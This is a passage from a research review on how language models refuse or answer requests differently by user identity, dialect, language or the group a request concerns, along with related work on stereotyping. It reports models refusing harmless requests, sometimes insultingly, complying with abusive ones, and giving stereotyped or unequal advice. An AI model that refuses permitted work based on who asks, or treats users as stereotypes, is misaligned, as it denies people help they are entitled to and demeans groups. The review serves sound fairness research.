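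The same experiment shows how averages can hide unequal treatment. Across the 22 models that gave usable answers in all eight languages tested, the average refusal rates for each language stayed within five percentage points of each other for every type of request. Individual models varied more between languages than chance would predict, but the languages with the most refusals differed from model to model, so the differences largely canceled out. Someone who uses one model in a language where it refuses often still meets those refusals. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. A preliminary check on eight models suggests that reasoning lowers refusals on average, but whether it also narrows the gaps between languages is unknown.

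Models sometimes refuse marginalized users less often. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found that refusals fell by about 15 percentage points when the speaker was blind or a janitor. Refusals rose by 20 points in Claude when a straight speaker's humor concerned bisexual people, and by about 16 points in DeepSeek when a White speaker's humor concerned Hispanic people. The paper argues that these differences penalize people for their identity instead of judging the request, and that extra leniency treats some groups as weak. But a joke's meaning can depend on who tells it. A joke about blindness is arguably a different request when it comes from a blind comedian, so equal refusal rates are a less obvious goal for humor than for science questions.

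### What these tests show about real users

A well-controlled test shows that changing a piece of text changes how often a model refuses, but not how often real members of a group are refused, which also depends on what they ask and how often their conversations contain that text.

Suppose a model has the refusal rates that Haq and Saldías measured for standard English and for the stated identities. If Black and White users ask the same questions and each group states its race in 2% of conversations, the overall rates are:

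- Black users: (2% × 28.9%) + (98% × 4.5%) = about 5.0%
- White users: (2% × 20.7%) + (98% × 4.5%) = about 4.8%

The gap of 8.2 percentage points shrinks to less than 0.2. But if a memory feature stores each user's race and adds it to every conversation, the full gap could return. This is why several of these studies mention ChatGPT's memory, which keeps details about users between conversations. A test with an artificial biography may be a poor model of someone typing a first question but a better one of a returning user whose profile the system has saved.

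The choice of demographic cue can even change which group a model appears to favor. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice to test three models, including GPT-5.2. Names, past conversations and direct statements signaled race and gender, and dialect also signaled race. In eight of nine combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favor Black users under at least one cue and White users under another. In 32.4% of cases, an audit using only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about which racial group the model favored.

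One reason is that cues change more than the user's apparent identity. For example, AAVE also changes a prompt's grammar and reading level, and past conversations add length and new topics. Another is that models often don't infer the intended identity. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of users who were described as Black, but fewer than 10% of those who wrote in AAVE and under 2% of those whose identity was conveyed through past conversations. A model can still treat AAVE speakers differently without identifying them as Black, which would affect them just as much.

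Tonneau and colleagues measured advice rather than refusals, which might be more consistent across cues. But the large difference between stating that one is Black and writing in AAVE suggests otherwise, at least for Gemma. Their recommendation to use several realistic cues and report each separately therefore seems sensible for refusals too. It would also stop evaluators from describing a model's reaction to one sentence as its treatment of a whole race.

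### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed several causes but tested few of them. People often judge non-native speakers to be less intelligent or trustworthy, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that models may absorb this bias from human writing in their training data. They did not test the idea, and it cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-4 and Llama 3 presumably learned from similar text but showed no comparable rise in refusals.

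Another possible cause is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's responses and developers adjust the model to produce responses that score well. If raters reward caution, a model may learn to withhold an answer from someone who seems likely to misunderstand it. In one refusal that closely fits this account, Claude said that the terminology seemed outside the user's life experience and that it did not want to mislead them. But a model's stated reason is weak evidence of what caused its behavior. Haq and Saldías cite more direct work by Mire and colleagues, who found that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, often gave lower scores to text in African American Language. This shows a bias in one part of training, but not that the bias leads to refusals.

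Haq and Saldías suspect the cause is safety training that reacts to explicit words such as "Black". The difference between the Black and White biographies is consistent with this, but a safety filter would not normally produce so many requests for clarification. Haq and Saldías also did not examine the model's internals.

Refusal rates can also change sharply between versions of a model. In tests by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, refusals on the offensiveness task fell from 87.36% in Llama 2 13B to 6.12% in Llama 3.1 8B, but rose from 0.19% in Gemma 7B to 13.18% in Gemma 2 9B. These changes suggest that developers' training choices strongly affect refusals, although the models also differ in size and data. To find out which choices matter, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues recommend comparing saved copies of one model from successive stages of its training. Developers are best placed to do this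 because they have the intermediate copies and know what changed between them.

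## Refusals that depend on which group a request concerns

Refusals can also depend on which group a request is about, regardless of who sends it. If a chatbot declined to write a short history of Judaism, that would be over-refusal, while writing insults about Jews on request would be harmful compliance. Over-refusal mostly hurts people who want to read or write about a group, many of whom belong to it. Harmful compliance hurts the people an abuser then targets, who may never have used the chatbot.

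A single refusal rate can hide both problems. In this invented example, an evaluator sends a model 50 harmless and 50 abusive requests about each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Refusals of abusive requests | 50 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |

A model could handle every request about group A correctly, refuse 20 harmless requests about group B and carry out 20 abusive ones, and still have the same overall refusal rate for both groups. Making the model more cautious would block more of the abuse aimed at group B, but probably more of the harmless requests too. Evaluators therefore need to separate harmless requests from abusive ones, then report an over-refusal rate for the harmless requests and a harmful compliance rate for the abusive ones.

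### Which groups models protect from abuse

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested only abusive requests. They turned 800 requests from an existing safety dataset into templates with a blank for the target, such as a request for a dialogue whose characters express prejudice towards some group. Filling each template with each of 41 groups, defined by gender, sexual orientation, religion or nationality, produced 32,800 prompts. They sent these to three 2024 models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

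| Type of group | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
| Gender | Transgender men, transgender women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jews | Taoists |

Muslims also ranked near the top in every model. Among sexual orientations, heterosexual people were the least protected in every model, but the most protected group varied.

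The exception was gender in GPT-4o, where the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.087). If GPT-4o treated all five gender groups alike, differences this large would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The paper's appendix gives a different p-value, 0.209, which is also not significant. Any gap is probably small because the test used 4,000 prompts about gender, though a null result doesn't prove equal treatment.

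Marginalized groups do worse in most audits, but here they usually had more protection. Khorramrouz and Levy still call this a bias, because the models wrote abuse about some groups that they declined to write about others. One could object that a joke about Canadians does less damage than the same joke about Jews. Hellman's theory of discrimination would support this objection, since it holds that the wrong of demeaning people depends on social context and power. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure the severity of each harm, so their results can't settle the point. The objection is more convincing for mild jokes than for some other templates, such as one asking for a blog post arguing that a group is unworthy of good education and health care. It also does little to explain the result for Taoists, a small minority in most countries. The models may be protecting the groups that come up most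 often in public discussion of prejudice, which are not always the groups that most need protection.

Requests about combined identities fit that explanation fairly well. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate well above the rate for the nationality or religion alone. In general, combining a well-protected identity with a less protected one produced about the same refusal rate as the well-protected identity alone.

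The refusal rates are more reliable than the compliance rates. A keyword filter identified most refusals, and each model then classified its own remaining responses as a refusal, a partial refusal or compliance. In a partial refusal, the model writes the abusive text but adds a disclaimer or ethical comment. Human annotators nearly always agreed with the full refusal labels, but much less often with the other two. Those two labels matter when counting harm, because someone can easily delete a disclaimer and keep the abusive text. Khorramrouz and Levy also ran each prompt only once.

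Protection can also differ greatly between minority groups. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark covering 16 such groups and found that the rate at which a single model resisted abusive requests varied by up to 42% depending on which group they targeted.

### Harmless requests that models refuse

In *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of over-refusal in Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They asked the models to complete harmless sentences about a named person, such as one about somebody getting on a plane, and changed only the name. The smallest model refused 22% of the prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White American names. The largest refused 40% and 26%, respectively.

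Some refusals were themselves insulting. The largest model suggested an art class when the sentence was about "John" signing up his children for something, but when it was about "Mohammed", the model declined to suggest activities that might promote violence. Chehbouni and colleagues call the refusal harmful, and such responses made up 9% of the largest model's output. An automatic toxicity classifier flagged none of them because the wording was polite. Refusals can also hide unfair preferences, because testers can't see how the model would have answered.

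The size of the gap depends on the names an evaluator picks. "Mohammed" and "Fatima" drew more refusals than "Shaheen" and "Jafar", so a different list of Muslim names would have given a different refusal rate for the group.

Over-refusal of this kind persists. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave two newer models 4,900 unfinished English sentences about social groups and their machine translations into Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused none in either language. GPT-5.2 refused 169 in English, 104 of them about race or ethnicity, and none in Swahili. This suggests that particular English words trigger the refusals.

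About 30 of the 169 refusals were for sentences about "a Black person". Zhang and colleagues report a 17.8% refusal rate for this group, but that seems to be the group's share of all 169 refusals. If each group appeared once in all 50 sentence templates, as the totals imply, GPT-5.2 refused about 60% of the sentences about a Black person.

These refusals are less clearly mistakes than those in the Llama 2 test. Zhang and colleagues call the templates neutral, but one of them begins "A [group] tends to...", which is hard to complete without generalizing. GPT-5.2 completed the sentences about race with stereotypes 39.2% of the time in English and 51.2% in Swahili. Some of its English refusals may have replaced stereotypes, and a user might reasonably prefer the refusal.

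### Refusing more does not guarantee better protection

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both kinds of error in 21 open-weight models. One of their four test sets, OR-Bench, has about 80,000 harmless requests that look risky and 655 harmful ones. Five of the models show how differently the two rates can combine:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
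|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused two in five harmless requests and still complied with more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did well on both kinds of request.

Over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated across all the models (−0.032), and Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's over-refusal rate gives essentially no information about how often it complies with harmful requests. This slightly overstates the result, which depends heavily on one model, Airavata. Without it, the published OR-Bench figures give a correlation of about −0.38, a moderate tendency for models that refuse more harmless requests to comply with fewer harmful ones. With so few models, even that could be due to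 chance. But Qwen's results show that a model can have a low rate of one error without having a high rate of the other.

The correlation is across models, so it does not show how any one model treats different groups. To examine this, Al Hasan and Biswas used ToxiGen, a set of about 251,000 statements about 13 groups, roughly half of them hostile. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.52% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.61% of all harmless prompts. In one example, the closely related Llama 3 8B declined to respond to a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

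This caution did not give Jewish people better protection. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.19% of the hostile prompts about them, almost as high as the highest rate, 0.20% for women. The lowest rate was 0.04%, for Muslims. All of these rates are tiny. With roughly 10,000 hostile prompts per group, the difference between Jewish people and Muslims is about 15 responses.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their evidence supports a serious problem in one model, Airavata, rather than a general pattern. Airavata complied with 8.99% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, more than twice its average of 4.22%, though its rate for physical disability was slightly below average. In most of the other models, the rate for mental disability was at or below the model's own average. DeepSeek-R1 7B, for instance,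 complied with 0.05% of hostile prompts about mental disability and 0.59% of those about Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety training data may contain too few examples of abuse aimed at disabled people, which is plausible but untested.

### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

Comparing refusal rates between groups can mislead if the test set contains more abusive prompts about one group than another. Models refuse abusive prompts more often, so that group's refusal rate will be higher even if a model treats both groups identically. Al Hasan and Biswas address this with a composition adjustment, which estimates what each group's refusal rate would be if every group had the same mix of abusive and harmless prompts.

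A hypothetical test set has 100 prompts about each of two groups. For both groups, a model refuses 90% of the abusive prompts and 10% of the harmless ones.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive prompts | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 80 |
| Refusals of abusive prompts | 72 | 18 |
| Refusals of harmless prompts | 2 | 8 |
| Observed refusal rate | 74% | 26% |

The observed rates differ by 48 percentage points, although the model treats the groups in exactly the same way. The adjustment takes three steps:

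1. Find the share of abusive prompts in the whole test set. Here it is 100 out of 200, or 50%.
2. Apply that share to each group's own refusal rates. For both groups this gives (50% × 90%) + (50% × 10%) = 50%.
3. Subtract the adjusted rate from the observed rate to get the gap Δ. For group X, Δ is 74 − 50 = +24 points, and for group Y it is 26 − 50 = −24 points.

The same calculation in symbols shows what Δ measures. Let *a* and *b* be the model's refusal rates for abusive and harmless prompts about a group. Let *p* be the abusive share of that group's prompts, and *q* the abusive share of the whole test set. Then:

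- observed rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*
- adjusted rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*
- Δ = (*p* − *q*)(*a* − *b*)

If a group's prompts have the same mix as the whole test set, *p* equals *q* and Δ is zero, however unfairly the model treats the group. Suppose half the prompts about each group are abusive, and the model refuses 90% of the abusive prompts for both groups. But it refuses 30% of the harmless prompts about group X and only 10% of those about group Y. The observed and adjusted rates are then equal, at 60% for X and 50% for Y, so Δ is zero for each group even though the adjusted rates differ by 10 points.

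Δ is therefore the part of a group's refusal rate that comes from the make-up of the test set. Any remaining bias appears in the difference between the groups' adjusted rates. Al Hasan and Biswas define Δ this way, but one of their captions describes a positive Δ as over-protection and a negative one as under-protection. By that description, Llama 3.1 8B would under-protect Jewish people, whose Δ is −0.53 points, even though it refuses harmless prompts about them more often than about any other group. The negative value probably just means that slightly fewer of the prompts about Jewish people were hostile.

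The adjustment makes little difference on ToxiGen, where no group's Δ exceeds 1.16 points in either direction. Even a perfect adjustment would not replace the two separate error rates. In the example that opened this section, groups A and B both have an adjusted rate of 50%, but the model still makes both kinds of error for group B.

### Small gaps and disagreeing judges

Several differences between groups are smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge every response. The judges agreed closely on over-refusal, putting Llama 3.1 8B's rate on ToxiGen at 8.61% and 8.71%. For harmful compliance, one judge gave 0.11% and the other 1.12%. That difference of about one percentage point is six times the gap between the groups the model protected most and least. The high over-refusal rate for prompts about Jewish people is therefore much better supported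 than any ranking of groups by harmful compliance.

A human check did not resolve the disagreement. One of the researchers reviewed 50 cases in which the judges reportedly disagreed, and sided with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. The two figures can't both be right, because when two judges label a response differently, the researcher can agree with at most one of them.

These tiny gaps are consistent with the large ones that Brito and colleagues found. Most models in the ToxiGen test complied with fewer than 1% of hostile prompts, so their compliance rates could differ only slightly between groups. The rates can differ more on prompts written to be harder to refuse. A small gap on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that a model would protect everyone equally against a determined abuser.

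### Pictures of people

Models that accept images can refuse according to who is in the picture. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six models computer-generated pictures of people from five groups and asked the same ten questions about each picture. Four of the models, including GPT-4o mini, refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. The other two refused often:

| Person in the picture | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
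|---|---|---|
| Asian | 50.8% | 64.7% |
| Hispanic | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| White | 36.6% | 58.3% |
| Black | 35.4% | 54.4% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 responses but only ten pictures, so one or two unusual pictures could affect a group's rate. Liao and colleagues repeated the test with real photographs, again ten per group, and the gaps persisted. Both models also refused more often for White people than for Black people, so they were not simply refusing to discuss minorities.

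Many of these refusals may have been right. Six of the questions asked for a description, but four invited a judgment of character that can't be made from a photograph, such as what kind of personality the person might have. LLaVA-NeXT, which hardly ever refused, linked skin tone and facial symmetry to personal qualities, which is worse than declining. But the gaps appeared for both kinds of question, and a blind user who wants a picture described gets less help from Qwen2-VL if the person in it is Asian.

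With some image requests, the main worry is that models comply. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) asked two image generators to alter 1,002 artificial faces so that each looked, for example, Hispanic and gay. OpenAI's model refused between 17% and 30% of requests, depending on where the faces came from, and Google's refused almost none. OpenAI's model refused requests to make faces look gay more often than requests to make them look straight, and refused requests for Asian and Hispanic faces more often than for Black or White ones. It also sometimes refused a request on one run and carried out the same request on another.

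Making a face look gay requires some idea of what gay people look like. Datta and colleagues found that image classifiers could tell the "gay" versions of faces from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time. Yet both models consistently declined to guess whether the person in a single photograph was gay. If altering the faces is as objectionable as guessing, models should close the gap in refusals between "gay" and "straight" requests by refusing more of them.

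### Who decides what is harmless

Both error rates depend on someone's judgment of which requests are harmless, and members of a group may disagree with outsiders about that. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection, are a hard case. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labeled each post. No system reliably matched their labels, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities.

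The comparison puts the systems at a slight disadvantage because the annotators assumed that each post's author belonged to the group, which a moderation system usually can't check. Chance and Chang tried adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, but this changed the models' stated reasons more than their decisions and did not solve the problem. An evaluator who relies on a similar model to sort harmless prompts from abusive ones could count a wrongful refusal as a correct one, which would make the over-refusal rate look lower than it is.

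## Stereotyping of groups and of users

A model that answers a request can still do harm if the answer relies on a stereotype. The stereotype may be about the people the model describes, as when every nurse in its stories is a woman, or about the user, as when the model advises a woman to ask for less pay than a man with the same experience.

*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines stereotypes as over-generalized beliefs about social groups that reproduce harmful social hierarchies. The belief that left-handed people like jazz would not count because, although it over-generalizes, it doesn't help to keep left-handed people in an inferior position.

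### How a belief over-generalizes

An early attempt to define stereotyping mathematically came from Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in representation*. In their simplest model, an observer has one member of a group in mind, called the exemplar, and sees every other member as more like that person than they really are:

*p*′ = (1 − α)*p* + α*c*

Here *p* is a person's true value on some trait, *c* is the exemplar's value, and *p*′ is the value the observer perceives. The strength of the stereotype, α, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (everyone in the group looks identical). Suppose an observer thinks Asian students are good at math, and their exemplar is a student who scores 90. If α is 0.5, the observer perceives an Asian student whose true score is 40 as scoring 65. The stereotype is flattering, but it may cause the student to miss out on help.

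A second model, which Abbasi and colleagues take from work by Bordalo and colleagues, shows how a stereotype can grow out of an accurate statistic when observers exaggerate whatever makes a group distinctive. Say that 10% of a group and 5% of everyone else work in finance:

1. For each kind of work, divide the group's share by everyone else's. This gives 10 / 5 = 2 for finance and 90 / 95 = 0.95 for all other work.
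2. Raise each ratio to a power ρ, which sets the strength of the stereotype. If ρ is 2, the results are 4 and 0.90.
3. Multiply by the group's true shares, which gives 10 × 4 = 40 and 90 × 0.90 = 81.
4. Rescale so that the shares add up to 100%. The perceived share in finance is 40 / (40 + 81), or 33%.

The observer is right that the group is over-represented in finance, but believes that a third of its members work there when only a tenth do.

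### Where the harm lies

Researchers disagree about what makes stereotyping harmful. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, start from the content of the output. They apply the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker does in saying something and the effects of saying it. Someone who asks "Can you pass the salt?" has made a request, whether or not anyone passes the salt. Similarly, a chatbot that writes "Gay men are not very masculine" has stereotyped gay men, whether or not any reader believes it.

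On this account, a stereotyping statement presents the members of a group as alike and as different from outsiders. It also treats the trait they supposedly share as a mark of genuine membership, which separates stereotyping from demeaning. For example, "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" is demeaning rather than stereotyping, because it insults bisexual people without suggesting that being messed up makes someone truly bisexual. Praise can also be a stereotype, as in the "model minority" myth.

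This definition lets evaluators classify text without tracking its effects on readers, but it explains the harm less well. Corvi and colleagues say the harm consists of entrenching a social hierarchy and occurs when a system produces the output. Even a sentence nobody reads would then be harmful, which is hard to accept without some account of how it affects anyone.

Chien and Danks (2024) instead define representational harms by their effects. In Corvi and colleagues' summary of that taxonomy, these harms are damage to people's psychological states, including how they understand identity, how much stress they feel from perceived danger or lack of control, and how they feel about themselves and their relationships. Finding such harms requires evidence from people, because how offensive an output looks may not show how much damage it does.

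Another complaint is about being treated as a type. An adviser who ignores what a woman has said about herself and responds only to her being a woman has arguably wronged her, even if she never finds out. In Hellman's theory, too, treatment can be demeaning even if nobody feels hurt. But this woman's complaint is an individual one, whereas Katzman and colleagues hold that representational harms damage the standing of a whole group and are not harms to specific individuals.

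### Hard cases

In the earlier example of a country where nine in ten nurses are women, suppose that nine in ten people in an image search for "nurse" are also women. The results would not be exaggerated under either of Abbasi and colleagues' models. They would also largely fall outside Corvi and colleagues' definition, because no single picture is a claim about women in general and the framework does not cover patterns across many outputs.

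Katzman and colleagues are more suspicious of such patterns and argue that even correct labels can stereotype. Some software tends to tag photographs of men with their professions and photographs of women with their appearance. Every tag may be true, but together the tags imply that work matters for men and looks matter for women. This argument is weaker for the nurses because the search engine applies the same rule to both sexes.

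So the accurate search page is not clearly a stereotype, though its effects could still justify a more even mix. *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier experiments in which gender-biased search results slightly distorted people's estimates of who does a job and reduced their sense of belonging. A chatbot that writes one story at a time is a clearer case of stereotyping. If it always picks the more likely sex for a nurse, a 90% share of women becomes 100% in its stories.

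Photo software that wrongly detects lipstick in pictures of men contradicts a stereotype and might weaken it. If harm depends on how people feel, the mistake is still harmful whenever it upsets men. But some men may be upset because they look down on men who wear make-up, and counting that reaction would mean calling the mistake harmful because of a prejudice. An account of harm based on effects therefore needs a way to discount certain reactions.

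In the last case, a chatbot tells a woman to ask for $95,000 and an equally qualified man to ask for $100,000, because women in that job earn less. The advice makes no claim about women, so a test of its content would probably not flag it, and it may accurately predict what she will be offered. Economists call this reasoning statistical discrimination, as when an employer who cannot observe an applicant's productivity uses the average for the applicant's group instead. Abbasi and colleagues regard this as a form of stereotyping, in which one group score replaces everyone's individual scores.

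Economists often defend the practice as a rational response to missing information. But this chatbot has that information, because the woman has described her experience. She also asked what she should request, not what women usually get, and a lower request could help sustain the pay gap. The strongest objection to the advice is that it treats her as a type. If she follows it and earns less, she also suffers an allocative harm.

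### Five ways to test a system

Katzman and colleagues sorted existing fairness tests for image-tagging software into five approaches and showed that each can detect stereotyping. Only one of the five, the performance approach, tests for an accuracy gap.

| Approach | Example of a test for stereotyping |
|---|---|
| Incidence | Does the system ever use tags such as "girly"? |
| Distribution | Does it tag men with their professions more often than women? |
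| Performance | Does it apply the tag "doctor" more accurately to men? |
| Perturbation | Do the tags differ between similar photographs of male and female chief executives? |
| Internals | When it wrongly tags a woman as a man, was it focusing on a truck in the picture? |

Fixing one representational harm can cause another. If developers force a system to apply the same mix of tags to Black and white football players, they may remove a stereotype but also hide some of the ways race has shaped the players' lives. Katzman and colleagues call this a form of erasure. They suggest the right balance depends on the use. A social media company might drop a risky tag, while developers of picture descriptions for blind people might decide that leaving information out is worse than sometimes getting it wrong.

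### How people react to stereotyped mistakes

Wang and colleagues measured effects on people, which none of those five approaches does, in a series of studies on photo-search software. They first asked 80 people in the United States whether everyday objects are stereotypically linked to women, men or neither. Only 13 of the 80 objects counted as stereotypes for more than half of those asked, including handbags for women and ties for men. Nobody linked keyboards to either sex, although earlier researchers had treated a model's tendency to see keyboards in photographs of men as a stereotype.

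Wang and colleagues then tested whether stereotyped mistakes change what people think or do. They asked 600 people to imagine searching their own phone's photo album, and showed each a page of results with one kind of mistake. Some mistakes reinforced a stereotype (such as wrongly finding ovens in pictures of women), some reversed it (ovens in pictures of men), and some were neutral (such as bowls in pictures of women). The participants then answered questions about their beliefs and attitudes, and tagged and captioned other images. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

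People reported feeling harmed by such mistakes. In one survey, 100 people rated how personally harmful they found them on a scale from 0 to 9. In another, 300 people used the same scale to rate how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed they felt about mistakes involving a wider range of objects. A positive number in this table means people rated the stereotyped mistake as more harmful than the alternative.

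| Stereotyped mistake compared with | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mistake (100 people) | +1.06 | +0.18 (not significant) |
| A reversed mistake (100 people) | +0.73 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| A neutral mistake (300 people) | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| A reversed mistake (300 people) | +0.25 | −0.34 |

In the larger survey, men were more bothered by reversed stereotypes than by ordinary ones. An exploratory analysis traced this to things people wear, such as lipstick. Wang and colleagues suggest that these men may have felt their masculinity was threatened, or may have been hostile to transgender people, and that designers should give such reactions less weight. The survey did not measure those motives, so this explanation is a guess. But the result supports their broader conclusion that designers cannot decide which mistakes to fix from reported harm alone.

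The lack of any change in beliefs is weak evidence that stereotyped outputs don't change beliefs, because participants saw a familiar stereotype only briefly, after a lifetime of meeting it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues recommend long-term studies. The ratings, in contrast, may overstate harm, because people asked how harmful a mistake is may report their opinions about stereotypes as well as their feelings. The differences in ratings were also small, at about one point or less on a ten-point scale.

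### Stereotypes in 650,000 stories

Multiple-choice tests of stereotyping have become too easy for the best models. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.7% on one widely used test, BBQ. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne et al., 2026) therefore tested 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, by having them write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified a situation, such as going to a job interview, and one fact about the main character, such as their religion, and the model chose everything else.

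Three language models then recorded each character's traits, and Le Jeune and colleagues looked for traits that occurred together unusually often. Their measure, lift, is a trait's frequency in one group of characters divided by its frequency among all characters. If 5% of a model's characters work in finance but 15% of its Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. They counted an association if it was statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

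This produced 1,580 associations. Lift compares a model's stories with one another, not with the real world, so many of the associations were harmless, such as older characters being retired. To find the harmful ones, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the UK. About eight of them rated each association on a five-point scale for whether it reinforced a harmful stereotype. Associations with a median rating of 4 or more counted as harmful.

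Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of them gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts and creative industries unusually often, and 12 gave Jewish characters jobs in finance unusually often. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Telling models not to write stereotypes reduced the number of harmful associations, but asking them for diverse and inclusive characters did not.

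The same models also rated how harmful the associations were, and their average ratings agreed moderately well with those of the human panel (rank correlation 0.62, where 1 would mean that both put the associations in the same order). The models rated stereotypes about income, education, religion, age and immigration status as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. These gaps were small, at most about 0.3 points, but they matter to a developer who uses a model to screen for stereotypes, because income and education were among the traits most often involved in harmful associations.

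The human ratings are not a neutral standard. About 90% of the British panel was White, and the raters judged pairs of traits without reading the stories. Roughly half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. The raters may not have recognized some stereotypes that are familiar outside Britain, so the true number of harmful associations is probably higher.

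### Judging people by how they write

A model can also stereotype the person whose words it is reading. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues published an early study of this in *Nature* in 2024, using models that are now old. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the study found little open bias against African Americans but substantial hidden bias against people who wrote in African American English. For instance, when the models read a criminal defendant's tweets, they were more likely to choose a severe sentence if the tweets were in that dialect.

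Bui and colleagues ran a similar test with seven German dialects and ten models, including GPT-5 Mini. They paired each of 350 Wikipedia texts in dialect with a standard German translation. The models had to decide, for example, which of the two writers should apply for work as a psychiatrist and which as a farmworker. In other versions, the prompt simply stated that one writer used a dialect. The bias score is the share of decisions that fit the stereotype minus the share that go against it, so it runs from −1 to +1.

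In decisions about education, GPT-5 Mini gave the writer of dialect text the less educated role more than 95% of the time, for a score of 0.91. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 when the prompt only named the dialect. Across the decision tests, naming a dialect usually produced more bias than using it, the opposite of what Hofmann and colleagues found for race. This may be because developers have trained models to avoid open racism but have paid little attention to dialect. Unusual spelling alone does not explain the bias, because standard German with random errors added produced less bias than dialect did on nearly every trait.

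These scores exaggerate how much dialect would matter in practice. When a model must assign one job to each writer based on little besides dialect, it can score near 1 by following a slight preference every time. The scores measure the direction and consistency of that preference, but not how much weight the model would give dialect if it also had a full résumé.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chatbot conversations with 1,396 people whose demographic details were known, and added the same questions to the end of each. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The answers should not have depended on who was asking, and a doctor checked this for the medical questions. They tested two models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

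On some topics, more than half of the questions drew significantly different answers for Black and White users, or for women and men. The differences did not all run against the same groups:

- **Salaries.** Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men, the reverse of the market-pay case. The largest average difference was just over $400.
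- **Benefits.** Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified, although the rules ignored gender.
- **Medical advice.** Both models were more likely to advise most non-White groups to see a doctor, and less likely to advise older people to do so.
- **Political facts.** Both models gave more liberal answers to women and Hispanic users, and more conservative answers to Black users.

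The figure of more than half measures how often a difference could be detected, not how large it was. With thousands of conversations, even tiny differences are detectable. Kearney and colleagues also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain. For yes-or-no questions, the average effects of race and gender in their charts are mostly no more than about 0.1 in log-odds, which would turn a 50% chance of a "yes" into about 52.5%.

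The cause may be what people said rather than how they said it, since different groups may have discussed different things and some users may have stated their identity outright. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. The experiment does provide good evidence that an earlier conversation can affect the answer to an unrelated question.

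### Advice to autistic users

Some users tell a chatbot about their identity because they want it to affect the answer. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, studied how chatbots respond when people asking for social advice say they are autistic. They listed 12 common stereotypes about autistic people and wrote a dilemma for each, such as whether to join coworkers for drinks or go home and rest. Six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generated variations on the dilemmas and then answered them, producing 345,000 responses.

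Wohn and colleagues first checked that each dilemma tested the intended stereotype. For the drinks invitation, the models should give different advice to a user who says "I am introverted" and one who says "I am extroverted". Nearly all the dilemmas passed in most models. The researchers then compared the advice for a user who says they are autistic with the advice for one who does not.

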